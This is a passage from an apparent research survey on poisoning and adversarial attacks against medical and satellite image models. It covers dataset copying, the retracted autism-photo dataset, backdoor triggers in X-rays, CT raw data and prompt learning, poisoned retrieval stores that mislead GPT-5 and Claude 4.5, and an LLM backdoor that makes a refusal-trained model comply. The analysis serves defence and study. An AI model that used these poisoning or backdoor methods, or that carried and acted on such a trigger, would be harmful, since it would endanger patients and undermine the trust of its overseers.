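|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 141 | 3 GB | 468 GB | 42.6% | 26.9% |
| ChestX-ray14 | Chest X-rays | 47 | 42 GB | 655 GB | 59.6% | 97.9% |
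| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 47 | 440 GB | 342 GB | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 13 | 554 GB | 62 GB | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| LIDC-IDRI | Lung CT | 43 | 69 GB | 540 GB | 20.9% | 18.6% |
| BraTS | Brain MRI | 383 | about 52 GB | 7.3 TB | 30.0% | 92.4% |

HAM10000 has one licence, which forbids commercial use. About 60 of its 141 copies state a licence, and they list 11 different ones. MIMIC-CXR also has copies on Kaggle, although its agreement forbids passing the images on. The counts are approximate because the team searched by name and kept a few entries that it could not identify or that contained trained models.

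A dataset's name does not reliably describe its contents. One Kaggle dataset called "ACDC lung" contains heart images, apparently because two unrelated medical datasets share the abbreviation ACDC. A copy of PAD-UFES-20, a skin-lesion dataset, contains images from ISIC. Someone who uploaded a set of mammograms explained, "I'm just uploading here this data as a backup".

Many uploaders keep only the images and disease labels. Without patient numbers, a user cannot tell whether two images show the same person, or find all of one patient's images if some turn out to be faulty. Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score based partly on whether the uploader filled in fields such as provenance. But the provenance entry can be as vague as "uses internet sources", and a dataset that its owner never plans to update can still score highly. Hugging Face keeps a history of each dataset's files, which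 helps users see changes made after the upload but not those made before it.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did not search for poisoned images, so their counts measure the opportunity to alter a dataset, not how often anyone has done so. They also think companies making AI for hospitals are unlikely to train only on open data, since such companies can buy images or obtain them through agreements. Academic models and early prototypes are probably more exposed.

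### Duplicates in satellite benchmarks

There is less evidence on satellite datasets. No one appears to have surveyed the overlaps between them on the scale of Kirchhoff's survey, or counted their copies on Kaggle or Hugging Face. The clearest figures come from one dataset, the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, which researchers use to train models that outline buildings.

*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) examined a dataset split into parts for training a model, checking it during development (validation) and testing it at the end. The paper found that 93.45% of the 60,317 validation images and 93.26% of the test images were also in the training set. The training set had only 29,338 distinct images out of 280,741, so each appeared almost ten times on average. Several published methods had overfitted, meaning they had learned these particular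 images too closely and would do worse on new ones.

An attacker who altered an image before this duplication could have had many copies of it in the training set. The copies would help if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, as Abtahi and colleagues argue, although ten copies of one image are probably less useful than ten different images. A false label repeated in the validation set would also go unnoticed, for the same reason as in the overlapping medical scans.

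AICrowd, at 93%, is an extreme case. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) collects earlier, much lower measurements for ordinary photographs. Between 1% and 5% of the images in common test sets also appeared in LAION-400M, and the highest overlap OpenAI found for CLIP's training data was 21.5%. Each team used its own method to find duplicates, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Satellite researchers often build new datasets from old ones. *CHOICE* (2024), which introduces a set of test questions about satellite images, reports that most of the main datasets pairing such images with text reuse a few common sources. For example, DIOR-RSVG, which tests whether a model can locate an object from a written description, takes its images from an older dataset called DIOR. In the examples *CHOICE* shows, models still marked nearly the same place after the quarter of the picture containing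 the object was covered. *CHOICE* concludes that the models already knew the answers. Some models may instead have guessed the position from the description and the rest of the scene, and a handful of examples is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A copied satellite image is easier to check than a copied medical scan if it keeps its coordinates and date, because anyone can compare it with the same scene in a public archive such as Sentinel-2's.

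### The autism photographs

The best-documented case of a faulty image dataset spreading began in 2019. A retired engineer downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, many from websites about autism, labelled half of them autistic and half not, and posted them on Kaggle. The Transmitter first reported the consequences in *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* (2025). The Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop pointed out that nobody can confirm any of the labels, because the dataset does not identify the children. It is also doubtful that the families agreed to this use of the pictures.

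Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for breaking its terms of service. The engineer then put the files on Google Drive and shared the link in comments on Kaggle. Other users had also posted copies on Kaggle, and the scientific publisher Springer Nature found two of them. They disappeared only after The Transmitter asked Google, which owns Kaggle, about the dataset. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a polemical blog post about research fraud, describes copies on other sites and a version on Kaggle that someone had expanded to 3,374 images. Kaggle later removed that version too.

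By December 2025, The Transmitter had found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. Springer Nature planned to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and had already retracted five. By March 2026 it had completed nearly all of these retractions, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had attached warnings to 25 articles. Elsevier and PLOS had retracted some of their papers, and Wiley had retracted two of its three. Dozens of other papers still had no notice. In April 2026 the Elsevier journal *Heliyon* added a warning to a paper that had used the expanded version.

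This was not a poisoning attack. The labels were unreliable throughout, and the dataset's description disclosed where the pictures came from, whereas a poisoner would more likely change a small part of a sound dataset and hide the change. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a backdoor would survive copying. It is also unclear how many working models were built from the dataset, since Smut Clyde suspects that many of the papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research, and that their authors may never have run the analyses.

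The case is better evidence of how little checking takes place. Six years passed between the first upload and Springer Nature's retractions, although anyone who read the description could have seen the problem. The publisher found the dataset only while investigating two suspicious papers, one of which had drawn attention for its odd wording. Its automatic checks are designed to detect problems such as plagiarism and missing trial numbers, not to assess datasets. An editor would find it much harder to notice a few altered scans in a respectable hospital dataset.

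Similar cases have since come to light. Smut Clyde describes a Kaggle collection of 1,024 "stroke faces" taken from Google Images, which includes duplicates, celebrities and drawings. A paper in *Scientific Reports* that used it now has an editor's note about the concerns. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports on more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images with no record of anyone's blood type.

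### Recalling a dataset

The publisher of an open dataset may have no list of users to notify when images prove faulty, and deleting the original files does not remove existing copies. In 2025, PLOS One published two papers based on versions of the autism dataset, about three years after Kaggle first removed it, and retracted both that December.

Someone trying to recall a dataset would first have to find its copies. Searching by name misses renamed copies, and few uploaders provide a permanent identifier. Perceptual hashes can help find them. Kirchhoff and colleagues have made about 526,000 hashes available for comparison through a website, so the maker of a new collection can check it for known scans without sharing any images. Because a match does not show how one dataset came to include the other's images, the team also proposes MAP, a short machine-readable record of a collection's sources.

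Finding the users is harder still. The Transmitter's search covered only people who had cited the dataset in a published paper, which leaves out companies and anyone who trained a model privately. Citations can also be wrong. EyePACS, a set of retina photographs, was available only to entrants in a 2015 Kaggle competition, under rules against sharing it elsewhere, but Smut Clyde found papers that describe it as public. One illustrated the dataset with pictures from an unrelated 2012 study, which a later correction credited. A publisher who contacted everyone citing EyePACS would reach some people who may never have had it and miss users of the unofficial copies.

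Warnings do not reliably reach people who already have the data. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset in the table above. Some of CheXpert's creators later helped write a detailed guide to it, but the dataset's page does not link to the guide. To collect such information in one place, the paper's team built a public database that connects 16 medical datasets with 24 later findings, annotations and derived datasets. The database relies on researchers to add new entries, and nobody yet checks the accuracy of entries.

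Deleting a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. The developer would have to know which version of the dataset a model was trained on, then retrain the model without the faulty images or remove their effect some other way. If the model was built from another organisation's model, as many are, that organisation would also need a record of which version it used.

Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, reports that Felix Ritchie, who studies data governance, suggested a register of validated and ethically collected datasets. Journals would reject papers that used any other dataset. The register would almost certainly have excluded the autism photographs. It would do less against poisoning, because a hospital dataset collected with proper consent could pass review even if it contained a few hundred altered scans, and because the rule would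 not bind companies that never submit papers.

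## What poisoned images do to medical and satellite models

A poisoned image does harm only after someone trains a model on it. The model is trained as if the image were genuine, and may learn a false rule that fits it. To measure the effect, researchers poison their own copies of public datasets, train models on them and compare the models' predictions on images with and without the trigger.

### How training produces a backdoor

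Training looks for the parameter values that give the lowest total loss over the whole training set. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, write this total for a poisoned dataset as two sums:

total loss = Σ_clean *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + Σ_poisoned *L*(*f*(*B*(*x*)), *η*(*y*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for image *x*, *y* is the correct label, and *L* is the loss. *B* adds the trigger to an image, and *η* gives the label the attacker wants. The training program has no record of which images are poisoned, so it fits the model to all of them.

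The total loss on clean X-rays falls when the model detects a collapsed lung, and the total loss on poisoned X-rays, which have a bright square in the corner, falls when the model outputs "no finding". The two rules rarely conflict, because the square distinguishes the poisoned images from the clean ones and a large network has enough capacity to learn both rules.

A model can learn a rule that applies to very few images because those images can come to account for much of the remaining loss. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of ChestX-ray14. Early in training, the clean images account for nearly all of the loss. Their loss drops as the model learns them, while the poisoned images keep a high loss because their labels contradict everything else the model has learned. If the average loss is, for illustration, 0.05 on clean images and 3 on poisoned ones, the poisoned 1% contributes 0.03 to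 the overall average and the clean 99% contributes about 0.05. The poisoned images then make up 38% of the remaining loss, and learning the trigger is the easiest way to reduce it. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the same losses would give the poisoned images only 0.6% of the total, which is why poisoning a very small share might fail.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because it uses clean images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines clean accuracy as the share of untouched test images that the model labels correctly. Even if one test image in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, a backdoor that worked every time would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

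Clean accuracy can still fall if the trigger is hard to see and the attacker has poisoned many images. The model then cannot reliably tell poisoned images from clean ones, and the false labels interfere with what it learns from the clean ones. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) reports this effect on a set of aerial photographs. With a very faint trigger, clean accuracy was about 92% at a poisoning rate of 10% but about 63% at 40%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has reason to keep the rate low or make the trigger more distinct.

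### Changing labels, images or both

Label-flipping changes the labels and leaves the images alone, so *B* in the formula has no effect. The model trains on similar images of collapsed lungs with contradictory labels that nothing in the images explains. If the attacker flips enough labels, clean accuracy drops and ordinary tests can reveal the damage. A few hundred random flips would probably make little difference among ChestX-ray14's accidental errors, but the same number concentrated on one rare disease could do much more damage.

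The basic backdoor attack changes both the image and the label. Abbasi and colleagues trace it to BadNets, in which researchers stamped a visible patch on a few training images and relabelled them. The attack succeeded almost every time and barely affected accuracy on clean images. Its weakness is that the image and label no longer match, so a radiologist who opened the file would see, for example, a collapsed lung labelled "no finding", even if the trigger was invisible.

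A clean-label backdoor avoids this mismatch. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as healthy X-rays correctly labelled "no finding", so *η*(*y*) = *y*. This attack is harder to carry out because the model can already classify these images from their real content and is less likely to learn the trigger. According to Abbasi and colleagues, attackers can get around this by making the real content slightly less useful for classification, either with small calculated changes or by generating new images.

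*CBV* (2026) applies clean-label poisoning to vision-language models, which take both images and text, and uses an image generator to make the poisoned pictures. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository but does not know the design of the victim's model and has no influence over how it is trained. This scenario closely matches the dataset uploads described earlier, and it gives the attacker much less knowledge and control than many backdoor experiments assume.

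A segmentation model labels every pixel instead of the whole picture, so the attacker alters part of a label map. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows on driving scenes that a backdoor can make a model miss an object, label one that isn't there, or mistake one kind of object or background for another. Some of the paper's backdoors affect only the object carrying the trigger and leave similar objects nearby correctly labelled. In a liver scan, the equivalent would be a model that outlines two tumours and omits a third.

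### Backdoors in CT scans

Most experiments on medical scans add the trigger to the finished image. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues added it earlier, to the raw data from a CT scanner.

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray energy passes through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs the measurements into slices that a doctor can read. Reconstruction spreads a pattern added to the measurements across the slice, often as visible noise and streaks. One research team calculated a trigger that would change the diagnosis while disturbing the reconstructed image as little as possible.

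The team tested the new trigger on a public set of low-dose chest CT scans from 104 people with COVID-19 and 56 without. The model had to tell the two groups apart. The table compares the new trigger with older methods that the team also applied to the raw data. Similarity is a standard score where 1 means the altered slice is identical to the original.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Similarity |
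|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.83% | – | – |
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.54% | 98.13% | 0.618 |
| Frequency pattern from a finished slice (FIBA) | 99.30% | 99.61% | 0.958 |
| Frequency pattern from raw data (FIBA) | 99.67% | 92.08% | 0.977 |
| New trigger, ignoring image quality | 99.76% | 100.00% | 0.047 |
| New trigger | 99.18% | 98.38% | 0.979 |

None of the attacks lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.65 percentage points, so a hospital that tested only on clean scans would have no reason to suspect any of these models. The new trigger's main advantage is a slightly cleaner picture, although one of the older methods succeeded a little more often. The attack worked on only 2.7% of scans at the lowest trigger strength, but on 97.9% at three times that strength.

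The results probably overstate how well the attack would work elsewhere. The team split the scans into training and test sets by image, not by patient, so neighbouring slices from the same person could appear in both. This makes the task easier for the model and may also make the attack easier. The paper also gives no poisoning rate, so it does not show how many altered scans an attacker would need.

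According to the paper, the attacker needs access only to the scanner or the connection from it. But the model must also have trained on scans with the trigger, and the researchers calculated the trigger using a model already trained for the same diagnosis. An outsider would need a surrogate model for that step. For public datasets, this means a trigger can enter before there is an image to inspect. If a hospital released slices reconstructed from altered measurements, its archive would contain no clean version to compare them with.

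### Backdoors in medical foundation models

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to particular tasks. Many medical foundation models are vision-language models. Like CLIP, they classify an image by matching it with short texts, such as "a histopathology image of" followed by each class name.

Prompt learning adapts the model by replacing the prompt's fixed wording with a short sequence of numbers learned from a few labelled images. The rest of the model stays unchanged. This suits hospitals with few labelled scans, but it also lets an attacker change the model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. BAPLe, an attack published in 2024, trained a poisoned prompt together with an invisible noise trigger. Khan and colleagues report success rates above 90% on several medical models and datasets, with accuracy on clean images preserved.

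BAPLe tested each poisoned prompt only on the model it was made for. Khan and colleagues moved the prompts and triggers, unchanged, to other models. They used two models for chest X-rays and general biomedical images (MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP), two for tissue slides (PLIP and QuiltNet) and six datasets. The backdoors transferred unevenly. They could work when moved from one model to another but do worse in the opposite direction, and the results varied with the dataset. A hospital that uses a different model from the attacker's may therefore still be vulnerable.

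These attackers have more control than someone who can only alter a public dataset. In one of the paper's scenarios, the attacker runs a service that trains prompts for customers, who supply clean images. In the other, the attacker posts finished prompts online. In both, the attacker runs the training and can adjust the prompt and the trigger to suit each other. The 90% figure is best read as what an attacker can achieve by controlling the adaptation step, and poisoned images alone would probably achieve less.

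### Poisoned reports that a model looks up

Given a new X-ray and a question, some medical systems search a collection of earlier images and reports, find the most similar image and pass its report to a language model along with the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model use information that was not in its training data. As a result, false information in the collection can affect the model's answers without any training.

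Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added 40 poisoned entries to each store, always less than 1% of its contents. Each entry paired a slightly altered image with a misleading report. The alteration made the search software rate the image as similar to a common type of case, so that many different queries would retrieve it. The reports contained believable errors, such as understating how serious a finding was, because models tend to correct obvious ones.

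The team tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on chest X-rays and tissue slides from five public datasets. The models' performance fell by an average of 8.78% compared with a clean store. The table gives GPT-5's results on yes-or-no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, on a scale where 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Score |
|---|---|
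| No store | 61% |
| Clean store | 73% |
| Poisoned store, two search systems | 63% and 67% |
| Only cases where the search returned a poisoned entry | 50% |

With a poisoned store, GPT-5 lost much of the benefit of looking things up but still did slightly better than with no store. It did worse than with no store only when it received a poisoned entry. Those cases may have been harder to begin with, so the attack may not explain the whole drop to 50%. Raising the poisoned share of the store to 8% made the search return a poisoned entry almost every time.

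Unlike training-data poisoning, this attack leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so deleting the false entries ends the problem at once, whereas a model with a backdoor keeps it even after its developer deletes the poisoned data. But this attack also starts working as soon as the false entry is in the store, without waiting for the next round of training. The attacker doesn't need to put a trigger in the patient's scan either, because an ordinary scan can retrieve the false report.

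Public datasets are exposed to both attacks. The stores in these experiments consisted of public collections, including MIMIC-CXR, which also has unofficial copies on Kaggle. A hospital that built its store from an altered copy could be affected even if it never trained a model.

### Backdoors in satellite scenes and maps

According to Dräger and colleagues, Brewer and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply backdoor attacks to satellite-image models. They stamped a plainly visible white square, 25 by 25 pixels, on the poisoned images. The attack seriously disrupted scene classification, in which a model assigns one label, such as "harbour" or "forest", to a whole picture.

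Dräger and colleagues wanted a trigger that people would overlook. They used a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version, holding broad areas of brightness and colour, and several layers of fine detail. They mixed the coarse version of a second image into each poisoned picture and kept the original detail, so roads and roofs stay sharp while the overall tone changes slightly. The second image was a blend of pictures from ten classes.

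They tested the attack on two datasets for scene classification, UC Merced and AID, and two for segmentation, Vaihingen and Zurich Summer. For the main comparison, they poisoned 30% of the training data and changed the poisoned labels to the next class on the list. They also retested the white square. The table gives results for one common network per task, ResNet18 for scenes and U-Net for segmentation. The clean scores are accuracy for scenes and average F1 for segmentation, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added pixels.

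| Dataset | Clean score, no attack | Clean score, wavelet attack | Wavelet success rate | White square success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 95.7% | 92.2% | 73.3% | 45.1% |
| AID | 94.7% | 91.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| Vaihingen | 83.0% | 81.1% | 85.9% | 37.5% |
| Zurich Summer | 77.1% | 75.2% | 87.4% | 11.2% |

The wavelet attack lowered clean performance by two to four points. On UC Merced, the white square lowered it by twelve, enough for a developer to notice. The square also did poorly in segmentation, perhaps because a mark in one corner has little connection with pixels on the other side, whereas the wavelet trigger covers the whole image. The choice of network made little difference on AID, where none of the 16 networks attacked labelled more than 7% of the triggered images correctly.

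Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, so these success rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway. When the team tried an older attack that warps the image slightly, one network on AID had a "success rate" of 24.3%, but it also mislabelled 22.2% of clean images, so almost all of that success was ordinary error. The wavelet results are too high to explain this way. Still, the team gave no figures for a clean model shown the triggered images, so some of the errors may come from the altered tone of the picture rather than the backdoor.

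The 30% poisoning rate is the larger problem, because it is far above what an attacker would achieve in a large dataset by buying domains or corrupting one hospital's contribution. It is more plausible for a small dataset that the attacker uploads.

### Extra spectral bands

The Vaihingen and Zurich Summer tests used red, green and near-infrared light. People cannot see near-infrared, but healthy plants reflect it strongly, which helps a model tell grass from bare soil or a green roof.

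Extra bands give an attacker more places to put a trigger. In EuroSAT, a reviewer looking at an ordinary colour picture would not see a trigger confined to the ten bands the picture leaves out, even if it were strong enough for the model to learn easily. The attacker would therefore avoid the usual trade-off between hiding a trigger and making it effective. It is less clear how well this works in practice, because Dräger and colleagues blended their trigger into the whole picture and did not isolate the near-infrared band.

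The same bands make it harder to carry out an attack with a real object. Paint that matches grass in visible light may look different in the near-infrared, so the object would need the right appearance in every band the model uses. A developer can also leave out bands that the task does not require, as the Zurich Summer experiment did with blue, which would remove any trigger that existed only in those bands.

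### Triggers placed on the ground

With a digital trigger, the attacker must alter an image after the satellite has taken it. An object on the ground avoids this step because the satellite photographs it as part of the scene. The lower the image's resolution, the larger the object must be to cover the same number of pixels. Brewer's white square of 25 by 25 pixels would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground in UC Merced, which has 0.3-metre pixels, and 250 metres wide in EuroSAT, whose Sentinel-2 images have ten-metre pixels. A tarpaulin could serve as the trigger in detailed aerial photographs, but not in Sentinel-2 scenes unless a much smaller trigger also worked.

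Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, tested the idea on SpaceNet, a public collection of high-resolution satellite images. Their model classified images of Shanghai by whether they contained a building. They added a patch only to training images without buildings and left the labels correct. They then put the patch on buildings in the test images, hoping the model would classify those images as "no building". They used software to find the buildings and keep each patch within a single roof, as a real object would be.

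An attacker could in principle poison a satellite dataset without touching a computer, by laying a pattern on empty ground and waiting for a satellite to photograph it. Labelers would correctly record that the image contains no building. The same pattern on a roof could later hide the building from a model trained on that image. But Lanier and colleagues found that this kind of attack was weak. This is likely because the poisoned images have correct labels, a general difficulty with clean-label attacks. The model could already recognize the ground as empty without the pattern, so it learned little from it. Of the satellite experiments, theirs made the most realistic assumptions about what an attacker could do, but its attack was the least effective.

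Real objects also look different from one picture to the next. Abbasi and colleagues report that items such as sunglasses and stickers can work well as triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) studied the effects of lighting, weather and seasons on patches photographed from the air. Its patches attacked models that were already trained, so the results do not show how well a backdoor would work, but a backdoor trigger on the ground would have to work under the same changing conditions.

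An everyday arrangement of objects may be easier to use as a trigger than a special pattern. *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead to trigger a backdoor in a model that finds objects in video. An attacker could stage this without printing anything, and a reviewer would see nothing strange in it. But innocent people carrying umbrellas could set off the backdoor by accident.

### Number of images or share of the dataset

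Much of the concern about large datasets rests on the claim that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset. Abtahi and colleagues apply this claim to hospital images, stating that an attack needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the model is trained on 10,000 images or a million. They cite BadNets for this, but that study used handwritten digits and traffic signs and did not compare datasets of those sizes.

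The strongest evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, as is normal practice. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest standard model and 0.00016% for the largest.

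The pattern also held when the team adapted an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor made the model comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This experiment is closer to medical practice, where developers often adapt an existing model to a modest set of scans.

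Souly and colleagues caution that they tested only a few simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors would survive the further training that commercial models receive. They also found that continued training on clean text could weaken the backdoors. The figure of 250 does not hold even across language models. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors in a model that operates software tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share of the data. But none of its 161 training runs produced a reliable backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data.

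There are good reasons to expect poisoned images to behave differently from poisoned text. A poisoned document in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, or word fragments, and several hundred of them were gibberish for the model to learn from. A poisoned X-ray supplies only one false label, which could make it less effective. But image models usually go through their training data many times, which could make each poisoned image more effective. Dräger and colleagues used 15 passes, so 250 poisoned images would have appeared 3,750 times. These two differences may or may not cancel out.

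Tests on images have mostly reported shares:

- Attacks on ordinary image classifiers generally need a poisoning rate of 1% to 10%, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025).
- In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of image trigger failed completely at 0.1% in LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Backdoors could still form at 1%.
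- *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers which did poorly at 1% in a similar model all worked well at about 5%.
- With the umbrella trigger in *CIS-BA*, the success rate levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%.

The share of poisoned images may matter, but these results can't separate its effect from the effect of their number. Each experiment changed the poisoning rate within a single dataset, so the two rose and fell together. An attack that failed at 0.1% could have failed because the share was too small or because there were too few poisoned images.

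A proper test of whether the number or the share of poisoned images matters would keep the number fixed and add clean images. The satellite experiments did roughly the reverse, keeping the share fixed while the number changed. Dräger and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training images in both scene datasets, which was 315 of 1,050 in UC Merced and 1,500 of 5,000 in AID. The wavelet attack's success rate was 73% on UC Merced and 96% on AID, and the white square's was 45% and 94%. If only the share mattered, each attack should have done about equally well on both datasets. The difference is only weak evidence that the number matters, because the datasets contain different classes. The AID models also received nearly five times as many training updates, since each model made 15 passes through its data.

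The best hint comes from attacks on models that learn from captioned images. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked CLIP-type models trained on 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures without significantly reducing clean accuracy. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that this attack needed a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which would be 300 images in the smaller dataset. In the later test by Carlini and colleagues, 1,000 replaced images per target were enough in a dataset of about 400 million. That is about three times as many images in a dataset more than 130 times larger. However, the later attack made the model misread particular pictures without a trigger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

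The table uses real dataset sizes to compare a fixed requirement of 250 images with a fixed requirement of 1% of the images. Neither is an established threshold for these datasets.

| Training set | Images or scans | 250 as a share | 1% as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, training half | 1,050 | 23.8% | 11 |
| AID, training half | 5,000 | 5.0% | 50 |
| EuroSAT | 27,000 | 0.93% | 270 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 0.22% | 1,121 |
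| Kirchhoff's merged collection | 564,885 | 0.044% | 5,649 |
| Hospital archive in Abtahi's scenario | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.00006% | 4.08 million |

The fixed rule of 250 poisoned images and the 1% rule require the same number at 25,000 images, close to the size of EuroSAT. For smaller datasets, the 1% rule is easier for the attacker to meet. For the million-image archive, it would require 10,000 poisoned scans, 40 times the fixed number and probably more than one technician could alter unnoticed. Abtahi's pneumonia scenario, with 250 to 300 altered images, works only if success depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the dataset.

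Whether an attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned images also matters to anyone who merges datasets. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of ChestX-ray14 and a developer adds clean X-rays until the training set is four times as large, the poisoned share falls to 0.25%, but all 1,121 poisoned images are still there. Merging may have disabled the attack if the share matters, but if the number matters, it has only made the poisoned images harder to find. No published experiment on medical or satellite images appears to have varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned images fixed, so developers have no good basis for relying on dilution.

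## How public images help attackers fool finished models

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's training data can still try to mislead the finished model by altering an image it will read, such as a scan that a clinic sends to diagnostic software. If the model is hidden, it is hard to know which pixels to change, but the attacker can use public images to train a surrogate model and study that instead.

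### Computing the alteration on a surrogate model

After training the surrogate, the attacker uses its parameters to compute a small change to a particular image that makes the surrogate misread it, then submits the altered image to the hidden target. If the target also misreads the image, the attack has transferred.

In the notation used earlier, the size of the change *δ* must not exceed *ε*. Most of the experiments below measure *δ* by its largest change to any single pixel, so each pixel can become brighter or darker by at most *ε*. The fast gradient sign method, which dates from 2014, finds such a change in one step:

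*x*_adv = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*))

The gradient ∇ₓ *L* shows how slightly brightening each pixel would change the loss. The method uses only the sign of that change, adding *ε* to a pixel if brightening it would raise the loss and subtracting *ε* otherwise.

For example, suppose a surrogate reads X-rays of only four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It computes

score = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2*x*₄ + 0.3

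and reports pneumonia if the score is above zero. The patient does have pneumonia, so lowering the score raises the loss. With *ε* = 0.02, the method darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others.

| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Change | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.40 | +0.02 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
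| 4 | −2 | 0.30 | +0.02 | 0.32 |

The score falls from 0.10 to −0.06, and the surrogate no longer reports pneumonia.

Suppose the hidden target has weights of 1.5, −2, 2 and −1 and gives the original image a score of 0.08. The same altered image scores 0.13 lower, at −0.05, so the attack transfers. If the target's second weight were +2 instead of −2, the score would fall only to 0.03 and the target would still classify the image as pneumonia. The attack transfers to the extent that the two models respond to the same pixels in the same direction.

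Real images have many pixels, which makes tiny changes more powerful. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. In a simple model whose weights are all the same size, changing every pixel in the worst direction shifts the score about 224 times as far as random changes of the same strength typically do, because random changes mostly cancel out.

A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within *ε*.

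### Why anyone would attack a medical model

Researchers at Harvard and MIT gave the first detailed account of the motives. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) combined an analysis of the US healthcare economy with attacks on three kinds of model. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) presented the argument in the journal *Science*.

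The main motive is fraud. American doctors and hospitals often earn more when they record a more serious diagnosis or perform more procedures, and by one estimate, medical fraud cost the US as much as $272 billion in 2011. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to respond by requiring software to confirm some diagnoses before paying claims. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter photographs of harmless moles so that the software recommended surgery. The example is based on a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations, though he did not use adversarial examples.

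Like doctors, drug companies and insurers can have a motive to alter medical images. A drug company could alter scans so that tumours appeared to shrink during a trial. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal retina photographs so that fewer patients qualified for eye surgery.

A fraudster could instead submit another patient's image, but X-rays, retinal scans and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect the swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial example passes this check because it is still an image of the right patient. It is also hard to catch by eye in a borderline case, where experts might disagree about the diagnosis.

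To test the risk, the team trained models on public collections of retina photographs, skin lesion images and chest X-rays (from ChestX-ray14). They computed image alterations using a surrogate model and tried them on a separately trained target model. They also tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous but work on many images. For comparison, they pasted in patches made from ordinary images that the model had classified with high confidence.

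| Input | Accuracy on retinas | Accuracy on X-rays | Accuracy on skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Imperceptible change from surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch from surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

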